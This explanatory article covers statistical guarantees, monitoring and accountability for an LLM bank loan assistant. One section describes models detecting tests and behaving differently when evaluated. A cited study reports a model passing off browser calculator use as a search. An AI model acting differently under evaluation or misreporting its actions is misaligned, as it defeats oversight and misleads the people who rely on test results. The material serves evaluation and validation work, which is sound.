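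Even a grader that seems accurate, with $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 2%, can overstate the failure rate. If the assistant fails in 1% of runs, the grader reports a failure rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the failures it reports are correct replies. With this grader, even a perfect assistant would pass the 299-run plan only 0.2% of the time. Bhardwaj uses a simpler calculation, multiplying the agent's chance of being right by the grader's, but this leaves out the wrong replies that a mistaken grader passes.

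False alarms are easy to correct, because the lending officer can review every reply that the grader marks as a failure. For a perfect assistant, that would be about six replies out of 299. Missed errors are harder to correct. If the grader catches only 70% of wrong replies, the validator needs 427 failure-free runs instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%, and must first know what share of wrong replies the grader catches.

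Estimating that share requires many wrong replies, and a good assistant produces few. An assistant that fails 1% of the time gives about ten wrong replies in a thousand. The validator can add to these by writing wrong replies on purpose and mixing them in. If the grader catches all 100 planted errors, its catch rate for errors of that kind is at least 97% with 95% confidence. But the assistant's own errors may be subtler than the planted ones, and a grader from the same model family may be prone to the same mistakes.

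The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and suggests comparing several graders. It also recommends weighing automated graders against fixed rules, which give the same verdict every time. If the assistant had to state its verdict in a set format, a short program could compare that verdict with the lending officer's.

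The same guidance mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines many automated grades with a few human ones. The grader marks all $N$ replies, the officer marks a random $n$ of them, and the average disagreement corrects the total:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - g_j)$$

Here $g$ is the grader's mark and $h$ is the officer's, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose the failure rate is 10%, the grader marks 5,000 replies, and the officer marks 300 and disagrees with the grader on 4% of them, equally often in each direction. The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the officer's marks alone. Adding the grader's marks therefore reduces the error about as much as 300 more officer's marks would. If failures are rare, the basic method can increase the error. With the same sample sizes, a failure rate of 1%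 and disagreement on 2% of replies, the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the officer's marks alone.

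## What a guarantee about a distribution covers

If the assistant answers 299 separately drawn customer questions without an error, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the assistant in its March configuration gives a wrong eligibility verdict in at most 1% of runs on questions like those customers sent that month. A statement of this form is a distributional guarantee. It is narrower than "99% accurate", which the bank might record instead.

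Let $L(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a failure and 0 if it isn't. If $\pi$ is the prompt population and $c$ the configuration, the failure rate is

$$R = \mathrm{E}_{x\sim\pi}\;\mathrm{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x,c)}\,[L(x,y)]$$

The validator computes a bound $U$ from the sample with a method that satisfies

$$\Pr(R \le U) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. Leaving out any part of the guarantee makes it much less useful:

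| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Wrong eligibility verdict | The bank may assume that the figure also covers privacy or rudeness |
| Prompt population | Questions customers sent in March | A supplier can test on easy questions |
| Configuration | Weights, system prompt and serving setup in March | The result may belong to a different product |
| Bound | At most 1% | "Rarely fails" could mean 1% or 0.001% |
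| Confidence level | 95% | The same 1% claim after 100 clean runs would have only 63% confidence |

The 95% describes the method, not this particular assistant. Suppose suppliers submit 100 assistants, of which 90 fail in 1% of runs and ten fail in 0.01%. About four or five of the 90 bad assistants and nearly all of the ten good ones will pass, so roughly a third of the approved assistants will be bad.

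### Hoeffding's bound

The exact method behind the 299-run plan needs pass or fail results. A lending officer might instead score each reply from 0 for fully correct to 1 for entirely wrong. Hoeffding's inequality works for any independent scores between 0 and 1, however they are distributed. If $\hat R$ is the average score over $n$ cases, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

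For 1,000 cases at 95% confidence, the square root is $\sqrt{2.996/2000} \approx 0.039$. An observed rate of 2% therefore gives a bound of 5.9%. Some papers use $\ln(2/\delta)$ in the formula, which adds 4.3 percentage points instead of 3.9.

Hoeffding's bound is loose when failures are rare, because it allows for the most variable scores possible. For 20 failures in 1,000 cases, the exact bound is about 2.9%. For no failures in 1,000 cases, it is 0.3%, compared with 3.9% from Hoeffding. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to one percentage point takes about 15,000 cases.

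### Deploying only a setting that passes

A bound can also help the bank choose how to run the assistant. The bank could have the assistant answer every question five times and refer the customer to a person unless enough answers agree. Requiring more agreement prevents some errors but sends more customers to staff.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general procedure for such choices. For the loan assistant, it works as follows:

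1. Collect calibration cases, here 1,000 customer questions with the lending officer's verdicts. They must come from the intended population, and nobody may have used them to build the assistant.
2. List the candidate settings in advance and apply each one to every case.
3. For each setting, test the null hypothesis that its failure rate exceeds the target. Rejecting this hypothesis at level $\delta$ amounts to finding an upper bound below the target.
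4. Correct for testing several settings. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of settings. Alternatively, the validator can test them in a fixed order, each at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first that doesn't pass.
5. Deploy a setting that passed. If none did, deploy nothing.

Suppose the bank allows wrong verdicts on at most 6% of questions and doesn't count referrals as errors. The validator starts with the strictest setting. The invented results are:

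| Runs that must agree | Customers referred | Wrong verdicts in 1,000 cases | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 30% | 12 | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 12% | 31 | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0% | 62 | 10.1% | 7.6% |

With Hoeffding's bound, only the strictest setting passes. With the exact bound, the four-out-of-five setting also passes, so 180 fewer customers in every 1,000 are referred. Agreement between runs is a poor measure of correctness, but this only increases the number of referrals and doesn't affect the guarantee.

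The bank may pick any setting that passed, even after comparing them on the same data. But if it reads the failures and rewrites the system prompt, it needs fresh cases to test the new prompt, which wasn't on the list.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a less cautious rule. For losses between 0 and 1, it picks the least strict setting $\lambda$ for which

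$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. With 1,000 cases, the added allowance is only about 0.1 points. Four out of five passes at 3.2%, and three out of five just misses the target at 6.3%.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. It limits the average loss over all the calibration sets the validator might have drawn, so the failure rate with the actual set can exceed the target. One of the paper's experiments tested tumor detection in images with a 10% target. The measured loss over 1,000 random splits of the data averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If those results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though some of that spread comes from measuring the loss on only 781 images. A bank that calibrates once and then serves customers for months would be better off with the confidence level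 that Learn then Test provides.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes stricter. The share of all questions that get a wrong verdict meets this condition, but the error rate among *answered* questions may not, since a stricter setting can also remove correct answers. Learn then Test does not require this condition, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal risk control to losses that don't meet it, provided the chosen setting changes little when the data change slightly.

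### Risk control for language models

Early applications to language models calibrated the procedures around the model without changing its weights. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) uses Learn then Test to build sets of sampled answers that contain at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. In *Prompt Risk Control* (2023), Zollo, Morrill and colleagues choose between system prompts using upper bounds on risk, because the prompt with the best average can still produce very bad results for some users.

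Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how often such guarantees are attainable across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. The six open-weight models were allowed to withhold answers. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a method based on sequential betting certified 80. Even the betting method left nearly 90% of the combinations uncertified.

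Simple arithmetic explains many of these failures. If a model is wrong on 24% of questions and the target is 10% of those it answers, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have to withhold a share $w$ such that

$$\frac{0.24-w}{1-w} = 0.10$$

which gives $w \approx 15.6\%$. Real detectors also withhold correct answers. A validator should therefore estimate the basic error rate first, since no choice of bound can make up for a model that is wrong too often.

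Newer work applies risk control to more complicated systems. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) shifts the output distribution towards reliable answers. Earlier methods deleted doubtful claims from finished text, which often left it disjointed. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) deals with systems that pass a question from one model to another. Separate guarantees for the stages don't automatically cover the whole system. For example, if three stages each fail in at most 1% of cases, the system can fail in up to 3%. If each 1% bound has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold can be as low as 85%.

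### The average and the single prompt

A 1% failure rate can mean that one prompt in 100 always fails, so a customer who enters that prompt gets wrong advice every time. *MiRD* (2026), which presents a method for answering open-ended questions, states that its guarantee controls the average failure rate but doesn't identify which cases will fail.

An average can also hide a badly served group. If 5% of questions come from self-employed customers, the assistant could fail on 20% of those and still meet a 1% limit overall. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents' tool calls. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never set the recipient, and a guarantee for the whole call can hide errors in the recipient field. The paper gives each type of field its own threshold and limit.

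The bank can do this for groups of customers, but it needs more questions. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, it needs 528 questions per group, or 5,280 in all, with no failures.

A finite sample generally cannot support a guarantee for every possible prompt, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A validator can still run one important prompt many times and bound its failure rate. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) does this while the model is in use, with a version of Hoeffding's bound that stays valid no matter when sampling stops.

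Such a bound covers only the exact wording of the prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to trick the model under test. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

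### Small rates at large scale

At a million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.01% produces 100 failures a day. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that near-perfect benchmark scores hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. At the same volume, a model with 99.9% reliability fails 1,000 times a day, and one with 99.999% reliability fails 10 times.

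To find rare failures, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy decoding, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When sampled 10,000 times per question at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Since plain sampling is expensive for rare failures, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal values so that it misbehaves more often, sample from this altered model $q$, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model $p$:

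$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,L(x,y_i)$$

If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 2% and the original with probability 0.002%, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

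In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train the altered model's weights, and they estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their estimates on GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. They tested only models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of runs.

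*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered one, and moves computing effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. It finds those answers using the model's internal values, so the validator of a closed model can't apply this method either.

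An estimate can also be badly wrong if the altered model fails differently from the tested one. The post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* mixes the tested model with a second one and extrapolates. A commenter points out that if the tested model's usual insult is "buffoon" and the second model's is "numbskull", adding more of the second model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation misses most of the insults.

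Underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that, on small models, the best estimator depended on how heavily they penalized underestimates. A bank worried about a catastrophic error may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate its probability.

### Extrapolating from a small test

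In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures on untested queries. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that one run produces the unwanted behavior. They then try to predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

They convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at the top of the range the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line:

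$$\ln \Pr(\psi_i > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the line implies that it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability above $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 should have a probability above $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%.

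The main experiments used queries, written by a Claude model, that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

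These are good results for forecasts of events absent from the test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for an acceptance decision. The method also provides no confidence level, so its forecasts aren't guarantees in the sense of Learn then Test. It assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The experiments met the second assumption by drawing both sets of queries from one pool.

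Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates in a similar forecast, which predicted the worst cases among unseen queries well. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so versions of the same question could fall on both sides of the split. This makes prediction easier than it would be with new questions.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast by Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

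One cause they identify is a rare type of prompt that is missing from the test. If one question in 10,000 belongs to such a type, a test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing none, while a service with a million queries a day will get about 100. A line fitted to the other questions' scores can't show how the model handles these. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In their two main test settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The bank's validator can't retrain a rented model, so would have to look for unusual questions on purpose.

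### When customers ask different questions

A guarantee can fail when the mix of questions changes, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of questions from self-employed customers and 0.5% of all others. If self-employed customers send 5% of the questions, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. If an advertising campaign raises their share to 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%. With separate results for each group, the validator can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix, as long as the questions within each group stay similar.

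Larger changes are harder to correct for. Kotte calibrated settings on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's basic error rate exceeded the target. The error rate among answered questions also exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't help. A monitor that had access to the correct answers certified none of the 16, so it gave no false assurance.

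The best protection is to test on recent real questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they counted the same misbehaviors in real traffic.

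For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which happened 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

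Outsiders can use public conversations instead. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. OpenAI reports that the WildChat forecasts were worst where current use differs most from the old chats, especially in technical and agentic work. The bank doesn't need public conversations because it has its own customers' questions.

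Replaying conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones.

### When a guarantee expires

A guarantee applies to one configuration, so it lapses when the provider changes the model or the bank edits the system prompt. The validator can then repeat the test or show that the new version is close enough to the old one. If the old failure rate was at most 1% and a comparison on the same population shows an increase of at most 2 percentage points, the new rate is at most 3%. With 95% confidence in each bound, the combined confidence is at least 90%. Each further update handled this way loosens the bound and lowers the confidence, so the validator eventually has to repeat the full test.

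Providers don't announce every change, so the bank also needs monitoring that detects silent updates. A fixed expiry date is sensible even if the monitoring finds nothing. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more during one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

### Models that recognize a test

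All these guarantees assume that the model responds to a test question as it would to the same question from a customer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, explains that a model may behave better than it would with customers because it is being tested, or worse because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

Strong evidence shows that models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals separating test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. Exam-style questions and similar formatting cues made most of the tests recognizable.

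Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of a test changed its safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Most of this research concerns harmful or deceptive behavior, so it offers little guidance on whether a loan assistant would apply the two-year rule more carefully in a test.

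More runs can't correct this error, because every run would share it. Replaying customer questions reduces it. In the OpenAI study, the model recognized or reasoned about a test in simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The bank's validator can also grade a random sample of the assistant's actual replies to customers, where there is no test for the model to recognize.

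## Whether distributional evidence can hold anyone accountable

Suppose the assistant tells the customer with fourteen months of accounts that she is eligible for a loan. She pays an accountant \$400 to prepare the application, and the bank turns it down. The assistant's verdict was wrong, even though the bank holds a valid guarantee that at most 1% of its eligibility verdicts are wrong.

Accountability means that a named party answers for an outcome, is judged against a standard, and faces consequences for falling short. A distributional guarantee sets a maximum failure rate as the standard and provides evidence that the assistant meets it. Someone still has to decide who answers for the failures and what consequences they face. The guarantee also describes a rate over many customers, while a customer's complaint is about a single reply.

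### Single cases and distributions in law

Courts judge one case at a time, and legal scholars have mostly studied machine learning the same way. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) object that these scholars focus on individual decisions and summary error rates, so they overlook the other results the same process could have produced.

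One example is a program that trains models to predict credit scores. Running it several times on different subsets of the data produces several models, which can give the same person different scores. If two applicants' distributions of scores overlap, some of the models may tell them apart while others don't. No one can check which models are right, because there is no true credit score, and anyone who examines only the model the lender used won't notice the disagreement.

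Each trained model in this example always gives the same person the same score. The variation comes from training, so an outsider can't observe it without retraining the model. A language model's answers vary from run to run, which the validator can observe by repeating the customer's question. The argument therefore applies at least as well to the loan assistant, and the evidence is much easier to collect.

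Cooper and colleagues also question the idea, common in writing on internet law, that "code is law", meaning that software regulates people much as legal rules do. The idea assumes that code always does the same thing under the same conditions. A program written to refuse applicants with less than 24 months of accounts will refuse all of them. But if an assistant has the same rule in its system prompt and breaks it in 10% of runs, the bank can't use the prompt to prove how it treated a particular customer.

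They call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory also describes those outputs. This distinction limits what statistics can prove. Random token draws are stochastic, but the machine-learning library PyTorch, for example, also chooses how to execute code as it runs, and those choices needn't follow any known probabilities. Server load and unannounced updates create the same difficulty for a hosted assistant. The validator can largely overcome it by choosing test times at random, which makes the sample representative of the test period, whatever caused the variation, but not of later periods.

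Cooper and colleagues discuss a rival account by Creel and Hellman, who argue that arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves but become wrong when they systematically shut the same person out of many opportunities. Suppose five banks rent the same assistant. If 10% of wordings of a question always fail, a customer who uses one of them gets wrong advice from all five banks. If instead every wording fails in 10% of runs, the chance of wrong advice from all five is one in 100,000. The overall failure rate is the same, but the repeatable assistant can do much more harm to a single person, so making outputs deterministic doesn't make an assistant fairer.

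The legal scholar evelyn douek had earlier called for a shift "from an individualistic approach to a probabilistic one", since errors are inevitable in systems that make decisions at scale. Cooper and colleagues are more cautious. They want legal scholars to consider distributions as well as single decisions, and argue that looking at distributions can strengthen the analysis of single decisions. They also say more legal work is needed to connect the two.

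### The customer's objection

The customer can answer that none of this concerns her. She asked one question and got one reply, and good advice to 99 other people doesn't repay her \$400. The bank and its supplier agreed on the 1% limit without her. It suits them because errors average out over their many customers, but she is applying for only one loan.

An applicant who is refused credit can also ask for a reason. "At most 1% of replies are wrong" is a frequency, and "the software drew an unlikely token" describes an event inside a computer. Neither refers to her accounts or the lending rules, and lenders often have a legal duty to give reasons that do. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants the right to learn the specific reasons they were refused credit.

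A guaranteed limit on a model's error rate could make things worse for a bank customer who complains about a reply. A bank that treats the limit as permission to make some errors will count her case as an expected error and close the complaint. But the error rate has no bearing on whether the reply she received was wrong, which anyone can check by comparing it with the lending rule.

A British Columbia tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024 without any statistics. The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow, and he had kept a screenshot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and awarded him about C\$650 in damages. Even if the airline had proved that the chatbot was right in 99% of its conversations, this passenger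 would still have relied on a wrong answer.

The objection is therefore right about whether the bank should answer for the reply it gave her. But that doesn't make distributional evidence useless for accountability, because the bank may also have a claim against its supplier, and a supervisor may have one against the bank.

### Sampling plans alongside liability

Manufacturers have long combined statistical claims about batches with liability for individual defects. In acceptance sampling, a car maker buying brake parts tests a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if few enough parts fail, so an accepted batch may contain some defective parts. The sampling plan applies only between the car maker and its supplier, and a driver hurt by a defective part can still sue. Under US law, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care.

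The bank can likewise rely on a distributional guarantee when it buys the assistant and still be accountable for every wrong reply. But the comparison doesn't show that the guarantee helps the customer, except by making errors rarer. The comparison also fits some uses of language models badly. A wrong eligibility verdict breaks the lending rule as clearly as a cracked brake part departs from its design, but a contract summary can be poor without violating any such specification.

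Product liability wouldn't help her much either, since it mainly covers injury and property damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product but doesn't cover purely financial losses like hers. She would have to rely on the law about misleading statements, as the airline passenger did.

### Proving a breach

A limit on the failure rate is most useful in the contract between the bank and its supplier. The bank can prove a breach if the contract allows at most 1% of eligibility verdicts to be wrong and specifies the question population and configuration, whereas a supplier who promises only an "accurate" assistant can keep disputing what that meant.

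Even a compliant assistant produces some wrong replies, so a single one isn't enough to show a breach of contract. Suppose the bank draws 1,000 stored replies at random and the lending officer finds 20 wrong. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would produce 20 or more wrong replies in such a sample only about 0.3% of the time, so the supplier has almost certainly broken the contract.

The verdict depends on who has to prove what. At the 5% level, these are the possible results from 1,000 replies:

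| Wrong replies | What the sample proves |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The failure rate is below 1% |
| 5 to 15 | Neither side's case |
| 16 or more | The failure rate is above 1% |

An assistant that fails in exactly 1% of runs gets an inconclusive result (the middle row) 92% of the time. The contract therefore has to specify who loses in that case. Before launch, it makes sense for the supplier to bear that risk, because the bank can wait. After launch, the parties may prefer to agree on a larger sample.

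Distributional evidence can also help the customer if it concerns her own question. Suppose the validator repeats her exact wording and the assistant gives the wrong verdict in 30% of runs. Ten test runs of that question would have had a 97% chance of revealing the fault. If the bank tested it and launched anyway, or never tested an obvious question about its own two-year rule, she has evidence of carelessness. If the fault occurs in one run in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that it would not have appeared even in 299 runs of her exact question. The bank may still owe her the \$400, but it's harder to argue that the bank should have known about the fault.

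Repeated runs can show unequal treatment as well. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects the arbitrariness of machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process, and derives a measure of self-consistency from the variance of predictions. The same idea works for the assistant. If it gives the wrong verdict in a share $q$ of runs, two customers who ask the identical question get different verdicts with probability

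$$2q(1-q)$$

At $q$ = 10% this is 18%. A customer who complains that the bank treats like cases differently can't prove it from one reply, but she can from a hundred runs of her question.

None of these figures gives her a reason for the verdict. The correct verdict follows from the lending rule, which requires two years of accounts, and she has fourteen months. The bank can explain that and admit that the assistant got it wrong. Asking the assistant to explain its mistake would only produce another draw from its output distribution. For decisions that affect people's rights, the safest arrangement is therefore to have a person or an ordinary program apply the rule, and to use the language model only to communicate the result.

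### Evidence before, during and after use

Each party in these disputes needs different evidence:

| Evidence | What it can prove | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional guarantee before launch | The tested configuration failed rarely enough on a stated population | The bank, deciding whether to launch, and its supervisor |
| Logs and replay after an incident | What the assistant told this customer, and how it came to do so | The customer, a court, and the bank in a claim against its supplier |
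| Continuing monitoring | How often the assistant fails in actual use, and whether that is changing | The bank's managers, its supplier and its supervisor |

A log is a record of what went into the model and what came out. To support a replay, it must contain the full conversation, the system prompt, any retrieved documents, the model version, the sampling settings, the seed and the reply. An agent's log must also contain the results of each tool call, because a web page or database may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

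The strength of a replay as evidence depends on the serving software. On a deterministic server, which runs somewhat slower than an ordinary one, replaying the logged input with the same seed should reproduce the reply exactly. A match shows that the logged configuration can produce that reply, while a mismatch means that either the record is wrong or the configuration has changed. If rounding differs between runs, a verifier with the weights and the seed can use DiFR to check whether each logged token was plausible.

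A bank that rents a closed model has neither the weights nor a reliable seed, so it can't reliably reproduce a wrong answer that a customer complains about. It can only ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the wrong answer appears. Even 100 correct replies wouldn't refute the complaint, since they show only that the failure rate on that question is probably below 3%. A stored copy of the original reply is much better evidence of what the customer saw.

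The bank usually holds the log, and the bank is the party the customer is complaining about. One remedy is to give the customer a copy of each conversation. Another is to deposit a cryptographic hash of each day's log with an outsider. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the log. An investigator can then check whether anyone has edited the log since that day, but not whether it was complete to begin with. Logs of loan conversations also contain personal and financial details, so the bank has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

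Monitoring catches changes that occur after the launch test. Suppose the lending officer grades 100 randomly chosen replies a week and raises the alarm if five or more are wrong. If the true failure rate stays at 1%, false alarms occur about once every five and a half years. If it jumps to 5%, the alarm sounds within two weeks on average. With 1,000 questions a day, about 600 customers will have received wrong advice by then. The weekly sample doesn't identify them, so the bank needs the logs to find them and put things right.

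Samples this small will nearly always miss very rare failures. For serious errors, such as disclosing another customer's data, the bank needs to screen every reply automatically and investigate complaints.

The three kinds of evidence therefore complement each other. A bank with only a guarantee can't tell the customer what happened in her case, and one with only logs learns about faults from complaints. A bank with only monitoring starts checking after the first customers have been exposed to the risk.

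### US guidance on bank models

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the current US guidance on validating bank models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly relevant to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets.

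Two of its ideas closely fit the methods for testing distributions. The first, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with real-world outcomes and flags errors that stay outside the bank's own performance thresholds. For the loan assistant, the lending officer's verdicts could serve as the real-world outcomes. The second, "effective challenge", is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes.

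Validation generally takes place before a model's first use. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, sound practice is to tell the people concerned about its limitations, and to restrict its use or watch it more closely. Under the guidance, the bank should also validate and monitor models bought from vendors, even if a vendor withholds its code, data or methods.

All of this would suit the loan assistant, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that predicts whether an applicant will repay, but not a chatbot that explains the same bank's lending rules. The bank is supposed to use its own risk management to determine the right controls for anything outside the scope.

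The guidance is also neither binding nor enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced plans to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

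American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that, despite the exclusion, examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI, and who challenges it. The OCC's next document supports this prediction.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Following an executive order from October 2026, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The agency drafted the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

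The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and James Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin. Gallagher also signed the April bulletin, which left a gap that the new framework partly fills, since the OCC considers the framework most applicable to generative and agentic systems.

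The framework has sixteen components. Its main principle is that controls such as human oversight and independent validation could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. Technical sophistication matters less than those consequences. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

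Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several provisions that bear on varying outputs:

- **Validation.** A bank may adapt its scope, frequency and independence to the system's non-determinism, its rate of change and its reliance on models that a third party keeps updating.
- **Monitoring.** Thresholds may reflect how much variation the bank expects. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.
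- **Testing.** Its range, rigor, frequency and independence may depend on how important the use is.
- **Accountability.** The board and senior managers may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use.

The OCC combines independent challenge and internal audit into one component of a group it calls "assurance". The group also includes testing, documentation and vendor risk, and its purpose is to provide evidence that the bank's controls keep working.

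The monitoring provision is the closest any of these US documents comes to the distributional view. It recognizes that some variation is normal and that an average can hide rare but serious failures. But the framework sets no sample size, confidence level or maximum failure rate, and nearly everything in it is something a bank "may" do. An examiner who reads that the assistant passed 20 test conversations therefore has to know from other sources that this is weak evidence.

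### State examiners and the question of consequences

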